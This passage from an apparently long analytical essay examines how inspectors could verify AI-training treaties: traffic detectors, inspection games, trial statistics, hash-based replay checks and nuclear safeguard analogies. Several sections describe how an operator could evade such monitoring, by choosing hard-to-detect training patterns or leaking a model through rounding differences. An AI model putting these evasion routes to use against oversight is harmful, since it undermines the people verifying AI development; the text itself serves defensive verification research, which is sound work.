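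The weakest case mattered here too. When the attacker had to distinguish one page from all others, a task where guessing is wrong half the time, the lower limit on the attacker's error under Tamaraw averaged 12.7% across pages. For the least protected page it was 2.9%, and no other defense had a higher minimum.

These limits rest on three assumptions:

- **The attacker uses a fixed set of features.** For the defense WTF-PAD, the limit was 69.8% with the features of a 2006 attack and 48.6% with those of a 2016 attack. In principle, the complete packet record gives a limit for every set of features, since no summary of the record can contain more information. In practice, estimates from complete records improved too slowly as data accumulated, and came out higher than the limits from good features.
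- **Training and test traces come from the same distribution.** Cherubin notes that a mismatch, such as a page that has changed, would make the attacker's task harder.
- **There is enough data.** The guarantee holds as the number of traces grows without limit, and nobody can prove how quickly the estimate approaches the true value. Cherubin could only check that the limits stayed below the errors of real attacks using the same features and that they were levelling off.

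The dependence on features became a bigger problem once neural networks began to learn their own features. In *DeepSE-WF*, Veicht, Renggli and Barradas (2022) found that limits calculated from hand-made features can greatly overstate a defense's security. They instead calculate the limit from features learned by a neural network, which brings it closer to what current attacks can achieve. Their estimates cover only closed worlds.

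An inspector is in the attacker's position, so a limit of this kind would show the lowest error rate a detector could achieve with a given set of features. It could expose an exaggerated claim if those features made the claimed accuracy impossible. But a low limit would not guarantee that any real detector came close to it, or that the limit would still apply once the operator changed its traffic. The estimate also counts misses and false alarms together, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when violations are rare.

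### How the detector changes the violation rate

In the earlier example of 500 clusters, the number of violators was fixed, but a government deciding whether to cheat will consider its chance of getting caught. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys rules it has some incentive to break.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €2, the fine for travelling without one is €40, and each check costs the transport company €1. If inspectors check 5% of passengers, a fare dodger pays €2 on average, the same as an honest passenger. If 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, so they form a Nash equilibrium. Halving the cost of a check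 would halve the equilibrium rate of fare dodging.

In the treaty version, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses S if the inspector catches it. Without false alarms, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection > G / (G + S)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the inspector needs to catch more than half of violations to deter cheating. At the mean rate of 86% for the detector in the table, a loss of about one-sixth of the gain would seem to be enough. At the adaptive rate of 40%, the loss would have to be more than one and a half times the gain. An inspector who relied on the mean could therefore expect compliance from a state that would do better by cheating.

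False alarms complicate the game because they cost both sides something. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would do better to stop checking, and the state could then cheat safely. Provided that detection is good enough to deter cheating whenever the inspector does check, the equilibrium probability of a violation is

v = 1 / (1 + K × TPR / FPR)

Here K is the extra harm to the inspector when a violation goes undetected, divided by the harm from a false alarm. The next table uses K = 10, and its last column applies Bayes' theorem with v as the base rate.

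| True positive rate | False positive rate | Probability of a violation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 0.25% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.11% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% |

In this model, a better detector reduces violations but doesn't change precision, because violations become rarer just fast enough to offset the detector's improvement. The error rates cancel out, so precision is always 1 / (1 + K).

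The inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In another version of the game, the inspector always checks and announces the detector's false positive rate beforehand. Accepting more false alarms means catching more violations, so the inspector chooses the lowest false positive rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, write that this kind of commitment, called leadership, applies naturally to inspections. In this equilibrium the state complies, so every alarm is false and the detector's precision is zero, even though the inspector has achieved the treaty's purpose.

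These results assume that both sides know the error rates and each other's gains and losses, which is unrealistic for a secret military or commercial project. Avenhaus offers the ticket model as practical advice on how often to check, but the treaty model only as insight into the problem. The treaty model still shows that precision alone is not enough to judge whether a detector is worth having.

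### The cost of hiding

Someone defending the detector in the first table could reply that pattern E would make training less efficient. If the gain from cheating and the loss from getting caught are both worth 100 units, a 40% chance of detection leaves the operator an expected profit of 20 units. Hiding the run would stop being worthwhile if the lost efficiency were worth more than those 20 units, which is one-fifth of the gain.

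In Cherubin's tests of web-browsing defences, Tamaraw more than tripled the number of packets and more than quadrupled page loading time. But WTF-PAD, which also made pages much harder to recognise, added no delay. Neither result shows how much overhead disguising traffic would add in a data center, where the traffic and equipment are very different.

A developer who excludes a pattern from the adaptive rate because it would slow training too much should measure the slowdown and explain why the operator would not accept it. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could accept training that was 20% slower. Whether a pattern slows training too much may change as training methods improve.

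### Keeping the detector secret

An operator who does not know how the detector works cannot be sure which pattern it misses. If the operator chose at random among the five patterns, the chance of detection would be 86%.

Keeping a detector secret gives less protection if other detectors have the same weaknesses. Overdorf and colleagues found that their three classifiers did worst on partly overlapping sets of sites, so someone who knew one classifier's results would have had some idea where the others failed. Using a secret method can also reveal it. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. A treaty inspector who follows up an alarm likewise gives the operator a hint about what caused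 it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the two sides to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that both sides have vetted. The operator needs to know that a tap will not be used to steal trade secrets, and the inspector needs to know that the operator has not tampered with it. Both sides also need to trust the program that analyses the traffic. If its workings are secret, an accused state can claim that the inspector invented the alarm, and other governments cannot check. A secret detector may also deter less, because the leadership game works only if the state believes the announced error rates.

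The two sides could publish the design of the taps and the detector but keep secret which randomly chosen hours the inspector will examine. This would make it harder for the operator to behave well only during inspections. Keeping the hours secret would not help with pattern E, which is hard to detect no matter which hours the inspector examines.

It is therefore safer to assume, when testing a detector, that the operator knows how it works. Website-fingerprinting researchers usually make the equivalent assumption that the attacker knows which defense the victim uses. If keeping the detector secret then makes evasion harder, the inspector has an extra margin of safety.

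### Several sensors at once

An operator may find it much harder to avoid several sensors than one. Suppose a power meter catches 90% of runs that use pattern E, and that its misses are independent of the network detector's. The chance that both miss a run is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, so the adaptive rate for the five patterns rises from 40% to 94%. Using both sensors also causes more false alarms, because an alarm from either one now counts. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 2%.

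The improvement depends on the misses being independent, but the errors of Overdorf and colleagues' three classifiers were not. Their error rates were 30%, 19% and 22%, so with independent errors all three would have been wrong on about 1.3% of traces. The published counts imply that all three were wrong on at least 9%.

This is the most convincing of the three replies, because those classifiers all analysed the same traffic, whereas a power meter or a whistleblower provides a different kind of evidence. But Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, operators will be able to get around the verification layers built into or attached to the chips. And because a network tap and a power meter both respond to the same training steps, a run that is hard to recognise with one may also be hard to recognise with the other.

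Separate tests of each sensor cannot show how often all the sensors miss the same run. To measure that, the developer would have to record each run with all the sensors at once and report the result for each pattern.

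## Testing a detector and acting on its alarms

A developer who claims that a detector is 99% accurate should be able to point to a trial that rules out the failures described so far. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common errors that such a trial should avoid, including unrepresentative data, shortcut features, laboratory-only tests and neglect of the base rate. Arp and colleagues looked for these errors in 30 papers from leading security conferences, four of them on website fingerprinting, and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers the data was at least partly unrepresentative, and in 73% the classifier benefited to some degree from information it would not have in practice. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that their own paper might contain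 at least one of the errors.

The errors have persisted. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Arp co-wrote, checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine errors, some of them new. Every paper had at least one, and only 15.7% of the errors found were acknowledged in the papers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the 2020 list before designing an experiment, and calls this a better use of a week than more tuning.

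### The trial, step by step

Before the test, the developer finalizes the detector, including its alarm threshold. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results gives the best score available in hindsight. An inspector could not match that score because real traffic arrives without labels. Arp and colleagues recommend setting the test data aside early and choosing all settings on separate data. Shadbeh and colleagues did this in their six-month test, but in their main comparison they apparently chose the thresholds on the test traces, so those scores may be slightly too high. To prove that the detector had not changed, a developer could publish a hash of it before the trial. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.

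The test recordings should come from clusters and operators absent from the training data, and each cluster should supply both covert training and lawful work. Otherwise the detector may recognise the source instead of the task. Arp and colleagues showed this with the malware classifier Drebin. They combined harmless Android apps from Google Play with malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and Drebin had a recall of 0.964. Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, recall fell to 0.846, while accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980.

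The test recordings should also be made later than the training data. The gap depends on how often the inspector plans to retrain the detector. If that is every six months, the test should include recordings made six months after the training data.

The lawful recordings should include the jobs most likely to cause false alarms, such as fine-tuning, scientific simulations with regular steps, and permitted training just below the treaty's limit. To check that the test is hard enough, the developer can also test a simple detector in the same trial, such as one that raises an alarm whenever traffic exceeds a fixed volume.

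Arp and colleagues ran this kind of check on Kitsune, an intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 neural networks. Their simple alternative counted the packets in each ten-second window and flagged unusual counts. They tested both on a two-hour recording of malware spreading through a small network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets and the simple alternative detected 99.6%. The attack was too conspicuous for the recording to show whether Kitsune's complexity was worthwhile.

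The developer should report precision for a range of base rates, because the parties to a treaty are unlikely to agree on one. The developer should also report the detection rate for each way of organising covert training and the false positive rate for each kind of lawful job, and state the worst results prominently. Arp and colleagues say that tests should usually assume an opponent who knows how the system works and looks for its weaknesses. A red team, a group hired to defeat the detector, could play this opponent and might find a pattern the developer had overlooked.

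The developer should repeat the trial on a schedule and after every change to the detector. Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95% to 58% in six months, so a detector that degraded as quickly would need a trial more than once a year. Each trial also needs new recordings, because developers learn something about a test set from every score they receive on it.

### Who could supply and hold the test data

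Operators are the best source of realistic lawful traffic, but they have reasons to distort the trial. An operator planning to cheat could supply recordings that make a weak detector look reliable, and one that dislikes monitoring could make a good detector fail by supplying only jobs that are hard to classify. The inspector should therefore choose at random which clusters to record and when, and verify a sample of the labels. A red team independent of both the developer and the operators could stage the covert training.

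Baker and colleagues suggest developing verification methods through pilot programs, for example with volunteer companies or government AI institutes. They also suggest red-team exercises, carried out by companies or intelligence agencies, or held as a public contest. A pilot could provide the first recordings from working clusters before a treaty is in place.

The developer must not see the test recordings before the trial, and operators won't want competitors to see them at all. Baker and colleagues propose analyzing data from taps and other sensors on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The recordings could stay on one of these clusters. The developer would submit the finished detector to it, and only the scores would leave.

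Even the scores are sensitive, because a would-be violator could use a table of detection rates to choose the pattern least likely to be detected. Keeping the table secret would cause the same trust problems as keeping the detector secret.

### How many windows a claim needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in a trial. Its true false positive rate, f, may still be above zero. If the trial used n independent lawful windows, the chance of seeing no false alarms was (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

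n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of f, ln(1 − f) is almost equal to −f, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

In the example of 500 clusters and one violator, the detector needed a false positive rate of 0.02% for nine in ten of its hourly alarms to be correct. Showing a rate that low would require running it on 3 / 0.0002, or 15,000, lawful windows without a false alarm. A detector whose true rate was exactly 0.02% would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, because it would average three false alarms in that many windows. A developer can allow for a few false alarms by planning a longer trial.

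| False alarms in the trial | Independent windows needed to show a rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 38,800 |

The developer has to choose the trial's length in advance, because someone who kept extending it until the result looked good would eventually benefit from a lucky stretch.

Shadbeh and colleagues deal with small counts in a similar way. When a test produces fewer than ten false positives, they replace the measured rate with the upper end of the Wilson score interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample. If p is the measured rate in n windows, the upper end is

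(p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. They then use this rate to calculate a cautious lower figure for r-precision. With no false positives, the formula gives about 3.8/n. This is slightly stricter than 3/n because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

Three false alarms in 15,000 windows give a measured rate of 0.02%, but the upper end of the Wilson interval is 0.059%. The next table shows how this uncertainty affects precision if the detector catches 95% of a violator's hours.

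| Share of clusters in violation | Precision at the measured rate | Precision at the Wilson upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 90% | 76% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 49% | 24% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 9% | 3% |

Measuring the detection rate requires a separate sample. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of runs that use a given pattern, the developer would have to stage 59 independent runs, and the detector would have to catch all of them. Testing five patterns at that standard would take 295 runs.

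### Why 15,000 hours from one cluster are not enough

One cluster could supply 15,000 hours of traffic in about 20 months, but those hours would not be independent. If each job ran for a week, the recordings would cover about 89 jobs. If the detector flagged either every hour of a job or none of them, the effective sample size would be 89. With no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would then be 3.3%, more than 160 times the target.

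In practice, errors are likely to be less uniform. A standard correction divides the number of windows by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of windows per job and ρ is the correlation between errors within a job. With 168 hourly windows per job and a correlation of only 0.1, the 15,000 windows are equivalent to about 850 independent ones, and the upper bound is 0.35%.

The 89 jobs would also share one operator, one set of switches and much of their software, so as evidence about other clusters they are a sample of one. The upper bound on the share of clusters where the detector fails would be 95%, which is almost uninformative.

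Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found that a single recording could distort the result. They divided their recordings of malicious and ordinary connections into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Precision was between 0.86 and 1.00 on four parts but 0.48 on the fifth, where one recording supplied 45% of the connections, none of them labelled malicious. To estimate the uncertainty in a later test, they randomly resampled whole recordings 2,000 times and recalculated the result each time. Resampling individual connections would have made the result look more certain than it was.

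A developer with 15,000 hours for a trial would therefore learn more from 30 hours on each of 500 clusters than from 20 months on one. If the treaty covered only those 500 clusters, the detector would also not need to generalise to unfamiliar equipment. The detector could still fail on jobs that no cluster had run during the trial.

### What should follow an alarm

Even when a detector is well tested, it is better to treat its alarm as a reason for a second check than as proof of a violation. In the example where five lawful jobs always look suspicious, combining a day's alarms leaves the inspector with one violator and five lawful clusters. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of violators under suspicion and clears 95% of lawful clusters. On average, 0.95 violators and 0.25 lawful clusters remain, so precision rises from 17% to 0.95 / 1.20, or 79%, but there is a 5% chance of clearing the violator.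 A third check of the same quality would raise precision to 99% and leave a 90% chance that the violator was still under suspicion.

These figures assume that each check's errors are independent of the errors before it. That assumption could fail for a power meter, which might respond to the same rhythm as the detector. If the meter cleared only one of the five lawful clusters, precision would rise only to 19%. The inspector could instead ask the operator to identify the job and then rerun part of its code on trusted computers. That check would not depend on the traffic's rhythm, so its errors should be less likely to coincide with the detector's.

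The second check would also reduce the need for intrusive inspections. If the suspicious jobs changed every week, remotely clearing 95% of the year's roughly 260 lawful clusters would leave about 13 for a site visit.

The inspector should also run the second check on some randomly chosen clusters that raised no alarm. This would make it harder for operators to tell which requests came from the detector, and it might reveal violations that the detector missed.

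Baker and colleagues suggest treating an operator's refusal to cooperate with the second check as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or making refusal itself a breach of the rules. Either policy would be easier to defend if the inspector could show that few lawful clusters were ever asked to undergo the second check. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make it harder for one state to use a doubtful alarm as a pretext.

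### Checking declarations without recognising training

The design by Cankaya and colleagues checks declared computations by repeating them, so it does not need a detector that recognises training. A device at the edge of the data center copies everything that enters or leaves, groups the packets and computes a hash of each group. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks a hash and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared computation, for example by running the same prompts through the same model, and checks that the output produces the same hash. The operator cannot make up a matching record afterwards, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.

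The operator has to store a lot of data. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimated 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

The inspector need not check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

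1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 challenges, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, regardless of how many records there are. The calculation is the same as for the 3/n bound, but here the challenges are independent even if the records are closely related, because the inspector chooses at random.

Random challenges are much less effective against a single covert transfer. A stolen or secretly trained one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the 1,260 petabytes, so 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25% chance of hitting any part of it. More efficient storage would make the model a larger share of the total, but the inspector would probably still need a way to choose suspicious records.

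The design avoids several of a detector's problems. It needs no examples of covert training, and a lawful job that resembles training is not flagged if its records match its declaration. False alarms are still possible, because an honest operator might lose a record or fail to reproduce a result. If one honest challenge in 10,000 failed, a round of 3,200 challenges would have a 27% chance of producing at least one false mismatch.

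The design also requires that every link out of the building pass through the device and that someone watch the site for hidden radio links or signals sent over the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that physical monitoring to others, and nobody has yet tested the complete device.

Cankaya and colleagues also leave the requirement of faithful replay to others. The same computation can give slightly different results on different runs, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The facility therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls every output. They expect the leak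 to shrink as developers make AI computations exactly repeatable.

Even with perfect replay, the device covers only the outside links and cannot prevent covert training inside the building. A short message could then carry a valuable answer from the finished model out of the building. To detect the training, an inspector would still need evidence from inside, such as readings from a network detector or power meter, or an account of how the chips spent their time.

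### How nuclear safeguards set their numbers

A trial can measure a detector's error rates, but the parties to a treaty must decide which rates are acceptable. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It describes its safeguards as a warning system and a deterrent, because they create a risk of early detection.

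The IAEA's model for its inspection agreements did not define what counted as timely detection or an adequate risk of discovery. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that task went to an advisory group of technical experts, which proposed numerical values in 1977. The group identified four quantities, each with a possible counterpart in an AI treaty.

| Quantity | In nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for AI training |
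|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The amount of missing material that inspectors must be able to detect | The amount of undeclared computation that inspectors must be able to detect |
| Detection time | How soon they must detect the loss | How soon they must detect the run, ideally before it ends |
| Detection probability | The chance of detecting a loss of that size | The chance of detecting a run of that size, for the hardest pattern |
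| False alarm probability | The chance of an alarm when nothing is missing | The chance of an alarm when all work is lawful |

For plants that handle low-enriched uranium, planners have aimed for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within about a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Inspectors compare how much material should be present with how much they measure. Measurement errors make small gaps normal, so inspectors raise an alarm only if the gap exceeds a set multiple of the errors' standard deviation.

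If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. To be detected 95% of the time, a loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. Meeting both targets therefore requires the 75 kilograms to equal at least 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the measurement error can be no more than about 23 kilograms.

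The targets also determine how many items inspectors check, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* explains. Suppose a store holds 1,000 drums, and a thief would have to empty 50 of them to obtain a significant quantity. If the thief did so, measuring about 60 drums at random would give inspectors roughly a 95% chance of finding at least one empty drum. The figure of 3,200 challenges comes from a similar calculation.

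A treaty could not just copy the nuclear percentages, because the number of false alarms also depends on the number of decisions. At 500 sites with one decision per site a year, a 5% false alarm probability produces about 25 false alarms a year. With one decision per cluster an hour on 500 clusters, it produces about 600 a day. Even the rate of 0.02% per hour would add up to about 875 false alarms a year across 500 clusters if the inspector counted each hour separately. The treaty would have to set the false alarm limit for the whole procedure, including the combination of windows and the second check.

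Nuclear inspectors can also estimate their false alarm probability from the known errors of their instruments. A training detector's false alarm rate depends on which lawful jobs the operators run, so inspectors can learn it only by testing the detector on those jobs, and they must test again when the jobs change.
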